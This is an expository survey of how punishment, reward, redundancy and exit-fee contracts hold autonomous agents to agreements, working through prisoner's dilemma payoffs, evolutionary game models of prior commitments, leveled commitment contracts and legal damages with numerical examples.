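# Punishment, reward and redundancy as ways to hold autonomous agents to cooperative commitments

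## Why agents break agreements, and the three remedies

An autonomous agent is a person, firm, robot or computer program that decides its own actions. Such agents often gain by working together, so they make agreements. For example, a supplier promises parts to a manufacturer, one computer agrees to store another's files, or a shopping program accepts an offer from a seller's program. None of them controls the others, so whoever acts first risks that the other won't do its part. Game theory, economics and computer science offer three remedies. Punishment leaves agents worse off if they break an agreement, and reward leaves them better off if they keep it. Redundancy assigns a task to more agents than it needs, on the assumption that some will fail.

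### The parts of a commitment

Munindar Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* treats a commitment as a relationship between a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. Each commitment has an antecedent, which must come true before the debtor has to act, and a consequent, which the debtor undertakes to bring about. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh 2008), C(x, y, r, u) means that x has committed to y that if r holds, x will bring about u. When a merchant tells a customer "if you pay, I will deliver the goods", x is the merchant, y the customer, r the payment and u the delivery. An unconditional promise is the special case in which r is true from the start.

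Once the customer pays, the commitment becomes detached, meaning the merchant owes delivery unconditionally. Delivery discharges the commitment. A commitment is violated if it is detached but never discharged, so a merchant who ships nothing to a customer who never paid has not violated it. The merchant may also deliver before being paid, since the definition doesn't require either event to come first. Singh therefore counts an agent as compliant if no run of the dealings ends with that agent as the debtor of a detached, undischarged commitment.

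Someone other than the creditor may benefit from a commitment. If a shipper promises a merchant to deliver a parcel to the merchant's customer, the customer gets the parcel, but the merchant is the creditor and the one who can release the shipper from the promise. Many commitments also arise inside an organisation that can enforce them. For example, a seller on eBay owes the goods to the buyer, and eBay might penalise a seller who fails to send them.

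A commitment differs from an intention. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding all 120. It counts on absentees, compensates anyone it leaves behind, and still gains on average. Singh does not regard this as deception, because the airline may have good evidence that no more than 100 people will turn up. The commitments exist regardless of what the airline expects or wants. This matters in practice because an outsider can find out whether a passenger boarded, but usually not what the airline intended.

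A commitment also differs from a rule inside the agent. A merchant who has promised a particular cello string may follow a private policy of sending the oldest one in stock. The customer cannot check that policy and has no claim on it. In the extreme case, an engineer who builds every agent in a system can program them to always do what the design requires. Singh, borrowing a term from earlier work, calls this regimentation and argues that it generally removes the need to model commitments. Commitments become useful when different parties build and run the agents, and any agent could fail to do what is required.

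### Three sources of breach

Suppose a supplier agreed to deliver parts by Friday and sent none. It may have sold them to a higher bidder. Its lorry may have broken down, or its ordering software may have misread the date. Or it may have wanted to stop the customer's factory, whatever the harm to itself. The customer sees the same missed delivery in each case, but a remedy that works for one cause may do nothing for another.

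The supplier that sold to a higher bidder is rational in the economist's sense. It keeps a commitment only if doing so maximises its own payoff, so changing the payoffs can change its behaviour. The supplier with the broken lorry failed through error. A fine may persuade it to service its lorries more often, but some will still break down after all the maintenance worth paying for, and the fine then falls on an agent that tried to comply. The hostile supplier values the damage itself, so a fine stops it only if the fine outweighs that value, and perhaps nobody else knows how large that value is. Computer scientists use the term Byzantine to cover both error and malice. A Byzantine agent may deviate in any way, whatever the incentives.

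A breach can have more than one cause. An airline overbooks for profit, but turns passengers away only when it misjudges how many will come. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, notes that agents may over-promise by accident or on purpose, and gives the example of ten parking spaces promised to twenty cars. Even that promise might hold if the drivers come at different hours.

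### A game in which breaking the agreement pays

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a rational agent's temptation not to cooperate. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Defecting raises a player's own payoff and lowers the other's. The payoffs here come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among agents built on language models. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

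| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Two rational players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

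A promise doesn't change these payoffs. Even if both players commit to cooperate, each still gains 1 by breaking the commitment.

Whether that is a problem depends on who builds the players. A single designer can program both to cooperate and collect a total of 4. With two designers, each can rewrite its own player to gain 1. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, made this point about the rules under which machines from different companies might bargain. They want such rules to be stable, meaning that no agent has an incentive to deviate from the agreed strategy. They contrast this with work on "social laws" for artificial agents, in which the agents obey because their designers built them to. Such a law may be unstable, because an agent could do better by breaking it while everyone else complies.

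In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, agents share a communication line, and each agent loses 1 for every unit of time it waits. A law that agents must queue works well enough if one firm supplies them all. But if a second firm connects its agents, it can save its customers the wait by having those agents ignore the queue. Stability therefore matters most in open systems, where new agents keep arriving with their own goals.

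Zlotkin and Rosenschein, however, assume that agents keep their public commitments and that someone can monitor this and, if necessary, enforce it. They also rule out payments between agents and any memory of earlier negotiations, so neither money nor reputation can enforce commitments in their model. We can use the payoffs in the table to work out what enforcement would require.

### Fines and rewards

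Suppose an authority detects a defection with probability *p* and then fines the defector an amount *F*. Against a cooperating partner, defection now pays 3 − *pF* on average, compared with 2 for cooperation. Against a defecting partner it pays 1 − *pF*, compared with 0. Both comparisons lead to the same condition:

*pF* ≥ 1

The detection probability times the fine must be at least the gain from defecting. Suppose the gain is 1. If the authority detects every defection, a fine of 1 leaves the agent indifferent, and any higher fine makes cooperation the better choice. If it detects one defection in four, the fine must be at least 4, and if it detects one in a hundred, at least 100. The authority can therefore save money by checking less often, provided it raises the fine to compensate.

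Fines are limited by what an agent can pay. An agent that owns only 3 cannot pay a fine of 4, so the authority has to detect at least one defection in three. An agent that can disappear before paying has in effect nothing to lose, which is one reason to demand a deposit in advance. The condition also assumes that agents care only about their average payoff. Zlotkin and Rosenschein make the same assumption, so their agents prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The fine would need to be smaller for a more risk-averse agent and larger for a risk-seeking one.

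Wrongful findings also raise the fine needed to deter defection. If the check finds against a compliant agent with probability *q*, cooperating agents lose *qF* on average, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ 1. If the check catches one defection in four and wrongly finds against a compliant agent one time in twenty, the fine has to rise from 4 to 5, and an agent that never defects still loses 0.25 per round on average. Honest agents whose errors look like defection are fined in the same way.

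A reward works on the other side of the comparison. Let the authority verify a compliant agent's conduct with probability *v* and pay it *R* when it does. Cooperation against a cooperating partner then yields 2 + *vR*, while defection still yields 3; against a defecting partner the figures are *vR* and 1. Cooperation is at least as good when

*vR* ≥ 1

If the authority checks one round in four, the reward must be 4. This gives agents the same incentive as the fine, but it costs the authority more when everyone complies. Under a system of fines, the authority would then collect nothing and pay only for the checking. Rewards add a payment of 4 to each agent whenever a check confirms compliance, which averages 1 per agent per round, or 2 for the pair. Mutual cooperation produces 4 in total and mutual defection produces 2, so the rewards cost as much as the whole gain from cooperating.

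The agents keep that money, but somebody must supply it every round. The agents could supply it themselves by each paying in 1 beforehand. The authority would then check everyone and return the 1 to those who complied, which turns the reward into a deposit. When few agents comply, though, rewards involve less money than fines. If one agent in ten cooperates, rewards average only 0.1 per agent, while the authority would have to collect fines averaging 0.9 per agent from a largely unwilling population. On these figures, rewards look better suited to starting cooperation, and fines to maintaining it once nearly everyone complies.

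### The prospect of future dealings

Agents that expect to meet again can punish each other without any authority. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability *δ*, and that both players follow a policy of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Game theorists know this as the grim trigger. A player who always cooperates gets 2 in every round, which adds up to 2/(1 − *δ*) on average. A player who defects now gets 3 once and 1 in each later round, or 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when

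2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so *δ* ≥ 1/2. Defection gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round, so the expected number of later rounds, *δ*/(1 − *δ*), must be at least one for the losses to offset the gain. These losses serve the same purpose as the fine. At a continuation probability of 0.8, which Tewolde and colleagues used in their main experiments on language models, a defector can expect to lose 4 for a gain of 1.

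The threat is credible because, once retaliation has begun, defecting is each player's best reply to a partner who defects. But this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, neither can be punished later for defecting in round ten, so both defect there. What happens in round nine then has no effect on round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even without a known end, cooperation may not begin. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best to defect too.

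Permanent retaliation works badly when players make mistakes. If each player defects by accident once in twenty rounds, the first slip comes after about ten rounds on average and ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat is milder. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so one defection brings one in return, and a player who resumes cooperating gets cooperation back a round later. With these payoffs it deters defection at the same threshold. Defecting once and then cooperating again yields 3 and 0, while steady cooperation yields 2 and 2, so a player gains nothing by defecting if *δ* is at least one half. Tit-for-tat did particularly well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated game. But when both players use it, a single slip sets off alternating retaliation, in which each player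 gets 3 and 0 in turn and averages about 1.5 a round instead of 2.

### Redundancy

Redundancy limits the damage from a bounded number of failures without changing the agents' motives. A manufacturer that orders the same part from three suppliers, each of which fails one time in ten, goes without only one time in a thousand, provided that the failures are independent. When more than one supplier delivers, the manufacturer has surplus parts. Burgess places responsibility on the recipient, who should expect some promises to fail and seek several sources. On his account, a client with no alternative has promised away its own independence. This is sound advice for the client, but it gives the supplier no reason to do better. Redundancy can cover both lorry breakdowns and occasional sabotage, because the manufacturer doesn't need to know why a delivery failed. If the product is an answer, and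 a false answer looks like a true one, the recipient has to compare several answers and take a vote. Redundancy works only while the number of failures stays within the bound. If three rational suppliers each gain 1 by defecting, all three will defect, and so will a fourth with the same incentive.

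## Agreements with compensation for breach in evolving populations

A supplier that gains 1 by breaking an agreement has no reason to break it if it then owes its customer more than 1. A contract can create that debt, but somebody has to pay for drawing it up, and the supplier has to sign it. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, modelled this with agents that play the prisoner's dilemma once and have no reputations. Before the game, an agent may propose that both cooperate, and pays a cost *A* to arrange the agreement. A partner that accepts and then defects pays the proposer compensation *K*. If the partner refuses, the two don't play.

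The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma table in the previous section, each reduced by 1. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one agent defects, it gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting still earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever its partner does. An agent that doesn't play gets 0, the same as from mutual defection.

Each agent follows one of four fixed strategies:

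- Proposers offer an agreement, pay for it, and cooperate if the partner accepts.
- Cooperators always cooperate. They accept agreements but never propose them.
- Refusers always defect and accept no agreement.
- Fake committers accept agreements and defect anyway.

The table gives the row agent's payoff when an agreement costs 0.05 to arrange and the compensation is 4, as in Han and colleagues' main example.

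| | Proposer | Cooperator | Refuser | Fake committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 0.975 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.95 |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Refuser** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fake committer** | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two proposers average 0.975 each because only one of them has to pay for the agreement. A fake committer gets 2 by defecting against a proposer, then pays 4 in compensation.

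### Imitation of better-paid strategies

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when agents copy others that earn more. The agents need not understand the game or work out their best move. In this model, an agent compares its average payoff with another agent's, and the further it is behind, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. In the main example, the probability of copying is 0.5 if both earn the same, 0.73 if the other agent earns 1 more, and 0.27 if the other agent earns 1 less. Occasionally an agent switches strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

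If random switches between strategies are rare, each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The population then spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy, so the model's results are reported as the share of time each strategy dominates. In a population of 100, proposers dominated 77% of the time, refusers 19%, and cooperators and fake committers 2% each. Proposers remained the most common when Han and colleagues raised the rate of random switching to one in ten.

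The compensation needed to keep out fake committers follows from the payoffs. In a large population, the strategy that earns more when each has half the agents is the one more likely to displace the other. A proposer's payoffs against its own kind and against a fake committer add up to (1 − *A*/2) + (−1 + *K* − *A*). A fake committer's add up to (2 − *K*) + 0. Proposers therefore have the advantage when

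*K* > 1 + 3*A*/4

Under a slightly stricter condition, *K* > 1 + 5*A*/6, a single proposer among fake committers is also more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone. With an arrangement cost *A* of 0.05, both thresholds are about 1.04. The 1 is the gain from defecting, so the condition is close to the one for a fine to deter defection, with most of the arrangement cost added. *A* must also be below 0.4, because proposers pay it whenever they meet a refuser and get nothing back.

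Proposers don't hold the population all the time because cooperators can gradually replace them. Cooperators accept every agreement but never pay for one, so they earn slightly more than proposers. But a population of cooperators has no defence against defectors, which soon take over. Proposers then displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again.

### Leaving the arrangement cost to others

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) added a fifth strategy, the free-rider, which cooperates if its partner has proposed and paid for an agreement and defects otherwise. Compensation has no effect on free-riders because they never break an agreement. They do well only when proposers are present, since two free-riders defect against each other and get 0. By the same half-and-half comparison, proposers keep the advantage as long as arranging the agreement costs less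 than 2/3. Above that, free-riders displace them and cooperation disappears.

Proposers can instead insist that the partner pay half the arrangement cost. A free-rider must then either contribute or forgo the game, and the limit on the cost rises from 2/3 to 2, the two agents' total gain from cooperating.

In 2013, Han and colleagues also compared agreements with costly punishment, in which an agent gives up something after the game to make a defector lose more. Punishers had to inflict a loss of about 14 to get as much cooperation as agreements produced at a low arrangement cost. Punishment did better when the arrangement cost was high, because punishers can penalise free-riders and proposers cannot.

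### When defectors punish cooperators

Defectors can also punish cooperators. This is called antisocial punishment, and experiments have found it among people in many countries. *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments* (Han, 2016) includes agents that cooperate and punish defectors, and agents that defect and punish cooperators. When the two types meet, both lose the same amount from punishing and being punished, so the defector keeps the payoff advantage it had before punishment.

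Cooperators that punish defectors can persist once they make up nearly the whole population. An antisocial punisher that enters such a population is punished by almost everyone it meets, and does worse than the others if it loses more from giving and receiving punishment than it gains by defecting. It is difficult for punishing cooperators to become that common when they start in a population of defectors.

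Prior agreements make it possible for punishing cooperators to replace antisocial punishers, which defect and punish cooperators. Agents that propose agreements play only with those that accept their terms, so an antisocial punisher that refuses can't punish them, and one that accepts and then defects owes them compensation. Proposers can therefore displace the antisocial punishers. Punishing cooperators can then displace the proposers, because they accept agreements without giving up payoff to arrange them and cooperate with each other without any agreement.

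Han calculated the outcome for 10,000 random combinations of payoffs and costs. On average, the population cooperated 8% of the time when agents could only punish, 41% when they could only make agreements, and 65% when they could do both. In one worked example, cooperators who punish made up the population 66% of the time. The 10,000 combinations are better evidence, because the payoffs printed for that example are not those of a prisoner's dilemma: a cooperator who meets a defector gets more than each player gets when both defect.

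The protection depends partly on a rule in Han's model that excludes costly punishment once an agreement is in force. A fake committer therefore cannot retaliate against the proposer that collects compensation from it, though a real debtor might.

### Agreements arranged by a central body

A central body can arrange agreements in place of individual proposers. *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) compares the two arrangements in a public goods game. Five agents each decide whether to put 1 into a common pot, which is tripled and shared equally among all five. An agent gets back only 0.6 from its own contribution, so contributing costs it 0.4, but everyone earns 2 if all five contribute. An agreement costs 0.5 to arrange, and a member that fails to contribute pays 4. In the main comparison,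 the agreement takes effect only if at least four agents join.

When agents arranged agreements themselves, proposers dominated the population 42% of the time and the various types of defector 45%. When a central body arranged them, agents that joined and contributed dominated 97% of the time. The difference arises because the central body splits the arrangement cost among all members, so no agent can join and cooperate while leaving a proposer to bear that cost.

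Agents outside the agreement still receive a share of the pot, so if one or two members are enough, an agent can stay out and benefit from the others' contributions. If four of the five agents must join, staying out may prevent any agreement. Han and colleagues show that compliant members can have the advantage over every other strategy only if the minimum membership is more than half the group. In their simulations, defectors prevailed when the minimum was one or two. With a minimum of four, their formulas allow an arrangement cost of up to about 2.2 and require a fine of only 0.4, the net cost of contributing.

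The comparison favours the central body because it arranges agreements as cheaply as the agents could and has no interests of its own. But it doesn't pass the fines on to the members that contributed, whereas agents that arrange their own agreements receive compensation.

### Joining an agreement and keeping it

A penalty for breach applies only to agents that have joined an agreement. *Institutional incentives for the evolution of committed cooperation* (Han, 2022) therefore treats participation and compliance as separate decisions. Agents decide whether to join an agreement, how to play if it takes effect, and how to play if it doesn't, which gives eight possible strategies. An institution can spend money on rewarding agents that join, rewarding members that comply, or punishing members that defect.

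Enforcement alone may leave too few members. Suppose that joining costs 0.6 whether or not the partner joins, and that members cooperate with each other but defect against outsiders. If half the population has joined, a member gets 1 when paired with another member and 0 when paired with an outsider, or −0.1 on average after the fee. Outsiders get 0, so membership shrinks. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because these members already comply. A payment of 0.2 for joining raises the members' average to 0.1, and membership grows. Once more than 60% have joined, membership is worth the fee and the institution can stop paying.

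Han found that, with a large enough budget, rewarding compliance produced more cooperation than punishing breach. This makes sense because only members can earn the reward, so it also attracts outsiders. Cooperation increased further when the institution set aside part of the budget for agents that joined, whether it spent the rest on reward or on punishment. Mistakes about joining also helped compliance persist, presumably because an agent that means to stay out sometimes joins by accident and then faces the consequences of defecting.

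The freedom to stay out can also make penalties more effective. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, considered penalties that maintain cooperation in a compulsory game only if enough agents already cooperate. When agents could leave the game, the same penalties always led to cooperation in the end. But an agent that leaves Sasaki's game avoids the risk of a penalty by giving up the joint venture, whereas an agent that declines the agreement in Han's model still plays and can still defect.

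Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, gave the institution a limited budget per agent. The institution spends part of it on rewarding agents for joining the agreement, and the rest on either rewarding members that comply or punishing those that don't. They also used a different game, in which two firms choose between a more and a less profitable technology, and their combined payoff is highest when they choose different ones. Under the agreement, the firm with the more profitable technology pays the other enough to make their payoffs equal.

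In one version, the firms get 5 and 1 before this payment and 3 each after it, so the better-placed firm gains 2 by withholding it. In the other, they get 2 and 1 before the payment, and the better-placed firm gains only 0.5 by withholding it. With a budget of 1 per agent, firms rarely coordinated in the first version, while rewards brought nearly full coordination in the second. The first version seems to have weaker natural incentives to coordinate, since a budget of 1 can outweigh a gain of 0.5 but not one of 2, although Ogbo and colleagues describe its incentives as stronger.

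The best division of the budget also differed between the two versions. In the first, moving money from compliance rewards to joining payments steadily reduced coordination. In the second, rewards worked well until joining payments took more than 90% of the budget, while punishment worked best when joining payments took about 60%. Ogbo and colleagues conclude that reward consistently does better than punishment, but their detailed results are more mixed. Reward led by up to 31 percentage points in the second version, but punishment led by up to 7.5 points in the first and by 11 points at some settings in the second.

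### Who pays, and when to switch from reward to punishment

In the original model, the agents pay for everything, with proposers covering the arrangement cost and defectors the compensation. Institutional incentives usually need money from outside. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) describes an external decision-maker, such as the United Nations or the European Union, with its own budget. Punishment uses up this budget too. The institution in the 2025 model spends one unit for every unit a defector loses, unlike an authority that collects and keeps fines.

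As in the previous section, rewards cost more as compliance rises, while punishment funded by the institution costs less, and nothing once everyone complies. Reward may therefore produce more cooperation than punishment of the same size but still cost much more to maintain.

*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) proposes starting with reward and moving to punishment. Its agents play a public goods game with no prior agreement, and an institution has a fixed sum to spend on incentives in each group. The incentive is stronger when the sum is spent on the smaller side, whether cooperators or defectors. In a group of five with a sum of 2, for example, the institution can give a lone cooperator 2 or take 0.5 from each of the four defectors. If four cooperate, it can give each of them 0.5 or take 2 from the one defector.

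If a unit of money has the same effect whether it is spent on reward or punishment, the institution should reward until half the population cooperates and punish from then on. It should switch sooner if punishment has more effect per unit. Chen and colleagues also prove that a sudden switch works better than a gradual one in a population where any agent may meet any other.

In their simulations, after a single agent defected in a cooperating population, restoring full cooperation through reward cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as through punishment. The combined policy, which switches between the two, cost about as much as punishment here, and less than either policy alone when establishing cooperation in the first place. When agents on a grid played only with their neighbours, the combined policy spread cooperation from one agent to the whole population with an incentive of 0.22 per agent.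 Reward alone left some defectors at that level, and punishment alone succeeded in an example with 0.75. Charging every agent an equal fee to fund the incentives made no difference, because it lowers all payoffs by the same amount.

People may not respond to incentives as these agents do. In the experiment reported in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, fines too small to make defection unprofitable still increased cooperation substantially, while rewards alone brought only small improvements.

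### Detection, collection and mistakes

The 2012 model assumes that a proposer notices every breach and collects the full compensation. If it collects only with probability *p*, the average amount collected, *pK*, has to meet the threshold instead, as Han and colleagues noted in 2013. With an arrangement cost of 0.05, a compensation of 4 is enough if proposers collect it a little more than 26% of the time. As with fines, the proposer may need a deposit in case its partner cannot pay. Courts sometimes have another option, and *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) gives the example of a promised item that the law can seize and hand to the person owed it.

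The cost of arranging an agreement matters less if the agreement covers many rounds. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) found this in repeated games where agents sometimes make mistakes. The most successful agents proposed agreements and kept them, but if their partner broke one, they defected for all the remaining rounds.

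Agents in the 2012 model never defect by accident. Suppose a cooperator did so in one agreement out of twenty. Each accidental defection would give it −2 instead of 1, lowering its average from 1 to 0.85. Accepting agreements would still be better than refusing them and getting 0, unless the agent defected by accident more than one time in three. If the compensation were 10 instead of 4, that limit would be one time in nine. Setting the compensation far above the threshold can therefore drive away partners that intend to comply.

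## Contracts that put a price on breach

In the models of the previous section, compensation was meant to prevent breach. But some breaches leave the parties better off overall. Suppose a supplier has promised to do a job for a buyer for 100. The job costs the supplier 80 and is worth 130 to the buyer. Before the supplier starts, an outsider offers 150 for the same work, and the supplier has time to serve only one of them. Serving the buyer creates a total gain of 130 − 80 = 50. Serving the outsider creates at least 150 − 80 = 70, but an unbreakable contract prevents this unless the buyer agrees to release the supplier.

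In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose a contract that either party may leave by paying the other a fee fixed in advance. They had introduced the idea for negotiating software in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*. The fee sets the level of commitment, which ranges from almost none when there is no fee to that of an ordinary contract when the fee is high enough.

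### The size of the fee

The supplier earns 20 by serving the buyer. If it leaves for an outside offer, it earns that offer minus the fee and its own cost of 80. It therefore leaves for any offer above 100 plus the fee.

With a fee of 30, the supplier leaves only for an offer above 130, which only an outsider who values the work more than the buyer does would make. The buyer gains 30 either way, by getting work worth 130 for a price of 100 if the supplier stays, or by collecting the fee if it leaves. Economists call this an efficient breach.

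A fee of 5 is too low because an outsider who values the work at 110 could hire the supplier for 108. The supplier would gain 3 and the outsider 2, but the buyer would receive 5 instead of 30, so the three together would lose 20. A fee of 100 is too high because the supplier would reject every offer up to 200, including the one for 150.

With a fee of 30, the supplier keeps the whole gain from leaving, but the buyer can ask for a lower price in return. Suppose an offer of 150 arrives one time in four. Both parties then expect to do better with a price of 98 and a fee of 32 than under the unbreakable contract. The buyer gets 32 whether the supplier stays or leaves, compared with 30 under the unbreakable contract. The supplier gets 18 when it stays and 38 when it leaves, which averages 23, compared with 20.

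The parties to an unbreakable contract could instead negotiate a release when the offer arrives. The buyer would accept any payment above 30, and the supplier could afford up to 50. But they might fail to agree on a figure in that range, and a fee fixed in advance saves them the bargaining.

The parties could also write a contract that lists the events in which the supplier may leave. Sandholm and Lesser point out that the parties may not foresee all the relevant events, and that the number of combinations of events quickly becomes unmanageable. Sometimes the only party that can observe an event has a reason to lie about it. An exit fee avoids this problem, because a supplier that invents an outside offer still has to pay. As with compensation, collecting the fee may require a deposit, which can be held in escrow.

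Exit fees also help software agents, which may need a lot of computation to work out what a contract is worth. An agent can bid on a rough estimate, do the full calculation only if it wins, and pay to leave if the contract turns out to be bad.

Some deals are possible only with exit fees. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a buyer who waits will find an outside price between 0 and 100, and a supplier who waits will get an outside offer between 0 and 110, with all values in each range equally likely. By waiting, the buyer would pay 50 on average and the supplier would earn 55, so no binding price suits both. If they instead agree on a price of 52.5, with an exit fee of 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the supplier, the buyer's average cost falls to 44.94 and the supplier's average earnings rise to 59.81, because each can still leave for an unusually good outside offer.

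### Waiting for the other side to leave

When both parties can leave, each has a reason to wait for the other to leave first. Suppose the buyer in the original example may leave for a fee of 20, equal to the profit the supplier would lose. If the buyer leaves, the supplier collects 20 and can accept its outside offer without paying anything.

Suppose the supplier has an outside offer of 135 and believes there is a one-in-five chance that the buyer will leave. Both must announce their decisions simultaneously, and both pay if both leave. If the supplier leaves, it earns 25, plus the buyer's fee if the buyer also leaves, for an average of 29. If it stays, it earns 75 if the buyer leaves and 20 otherwise, for an average of 31. It therefore stays, even though the outsider values the work more than the buyer does. If the buyer is also waiting for the other side to leave, they may both stay in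 a contract that each would gain by leaving.

How long the supplier holds out depends on what it loses by leaving unnecessarily, that is, when the buyer would have left anyway.

| Rule | Loss from leaving unnecessarily | Supplier leaves for offers above |
|---|---|---|
| Both decide at once; neither pays if both leave | The buyer's fee, 20 | 135 |
| Both decide at once; both pay if both leave | Its own fee, 30 | 137.5 |
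| The supplier must decide first | Both fees, 50 | 142.5 |

Sandholm and Lesser conclude that agents are always most willing to leave under the rule that neither pays. Their formulas support this only for the party with the higher fee. In their numerical example, the buyer has the lower fee and leaves for outside prices below 20.50 under the rule that both pay, but only below 19.03 under the rule that neither does.

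A lower fee can offset the waiting. Under the rule that both pay, a fee of 24 would bring the supplier's threshold back to 130 if the buyer still left one time in five. Sandholm and Lesser prove that, under mild conditions on the outside offers, for any binding contract there is one with exit fees that gives both parties more on average. In their proof, they rule out strategic waiting by setting one party's fee so high that only the other would ever leave.

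The proof assumes that the party left behind can still use its outside offer. Suppose the supplier has to turn away its only other customer to sign. If the buyer then leaves, the supplier gets the exit fee but has no work. Sandholm and Lesser show that exit fees bring no benefit if the supplier's remaining alternative is poor enough, because the buyer's departure then produces no joint gain on average. The parties also need a fair idea of each other's prospects. A supplier that overestimates the buyer's chance of leaving will wait too long, which can also hurt the buyer.

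### Fees that depend on the harm

The best fee may change after the parties sign. In *Reasoning About Commitments and Penalties for Coordination Between Autonomous Agents*, Excelente-Toledo, Bourne and Jennings (2001) therefore let agents set and revise both their commitment to each other and the sanction for dropping it. The agents work in a grid world and decide when to ask for help, when to agree to help, and when to abandon an agreement for a better opportunity. The experiments cover three levels of commitment (total, partial and loose) and three kinds of sanction (fixed, partial and sunk cost). The hypothesis is that agents coordinate more effectively if they can adjust both the commitment and the sanction to their circumstances.

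Courts also adjust the payment, usually by assessing the harm after a breach. Groza (2013), in *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents*, builds several legal remedies into DEMCA, a simulated market in which software agents trade along a supply chain. To compare these remedies in the example of the supplier and the buyer, suppose the buyer has spent 10 on preparations and could have hired a rival supplier for 110 when it signed.

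| Remedy | Leaves the buyer as well off as if | Payment | Supplier leaves for offers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance damages | it had signed no contract | 10 | 110 |
| Opportunity-cost damages | it had hired the rival | 20 | 120 |
| Expectation damages | the supplier had done the work | 30 | 130 |

Only expectation damages cover the buyer's whole loss and so equal the efficient fee. DEMCA also allows a fixed penalty or a percentage of the price, which the parties can choose.

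If the buyer can still hire the rival for 110 after the breach, it loses 10. Groza's formula reduces expectation damages to that difference in price, so the supplier can accept an outside offer of 120. The breach is efficient because both customers get the work done. A fee of 30 fixed at signing would have prevented it.

Damages are harder to calculate when the victim has other contracts. In one of Groza's examples, a producer buys three inputs for 5, 9 and 12 and has sold its product for 34. If the supplier of the third input withdraws, expectation damages are 8, the producer's lost profit. But 8 compensates the producer fully only if it can recover the 14 it paid for the other inputs and get out of its own sale at no cost. Groza calculates reliance damages of 3, the sum of what the producer saved on those two inputs relative to its bids and the amount by which the sale price exceeded its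 asking price. This seems too low for a remedy meant to undo the effects of signing.

The market also needs a measure of how much each agent values its goods, which DEMCA takes from the agents' bids. Groza argues that DEMCA's auction gives agents a strong incentive to bid their true valuations. Damages may weaken that incentive, since a buyer that expects a breach could bid more to claim more in damages. Groza suggests that remedies based on market conditions could be efficient even if agents don't know the amount in advance, but leaves this to further experiments.

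### Contracts between learning agents

Unlike an exit fee, which applies to one act, a contract can attach payments to everything the agents do. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, studied such contracts between reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. One agent proposes a rule specifying who pays whom for each combination of circumstances and actions. If all the others accept, the rule applies for the rest of the game; otherwise, they play without it. Agents can still take any action, but the payments are automatic, so nobody can evade them.

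Christoffersen and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the table in the first section, each reduced by 3. Their contract requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5. With the first section's payoffs, a lone defector then gets 1.5 instead of 3, and its partner gets 1.5 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel and each still gets 1. Cooperating is therefore better than defecting by 0.5, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating better, the same threshold as for a fine that an authority always collects. Both players want the contract because they get 2 each with it and 1 each without it.

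Christoffersen and colleagues generalize this result by proving that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This excludes empty threats, such as an agent's threat to refuse work that would benefit it once the contract was in force.

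The agents must be able to observe the full state of the game, and the available contracts must allow sufficiently large payments for any state and combination of actions. If the next state always reveals who deviated, simpler contracts that depend only on states are enough. The payments may have to be as large as the highest reward per round divided by one minus the discount factor. With rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.8, that is 15, which an agent with few assets may not have.

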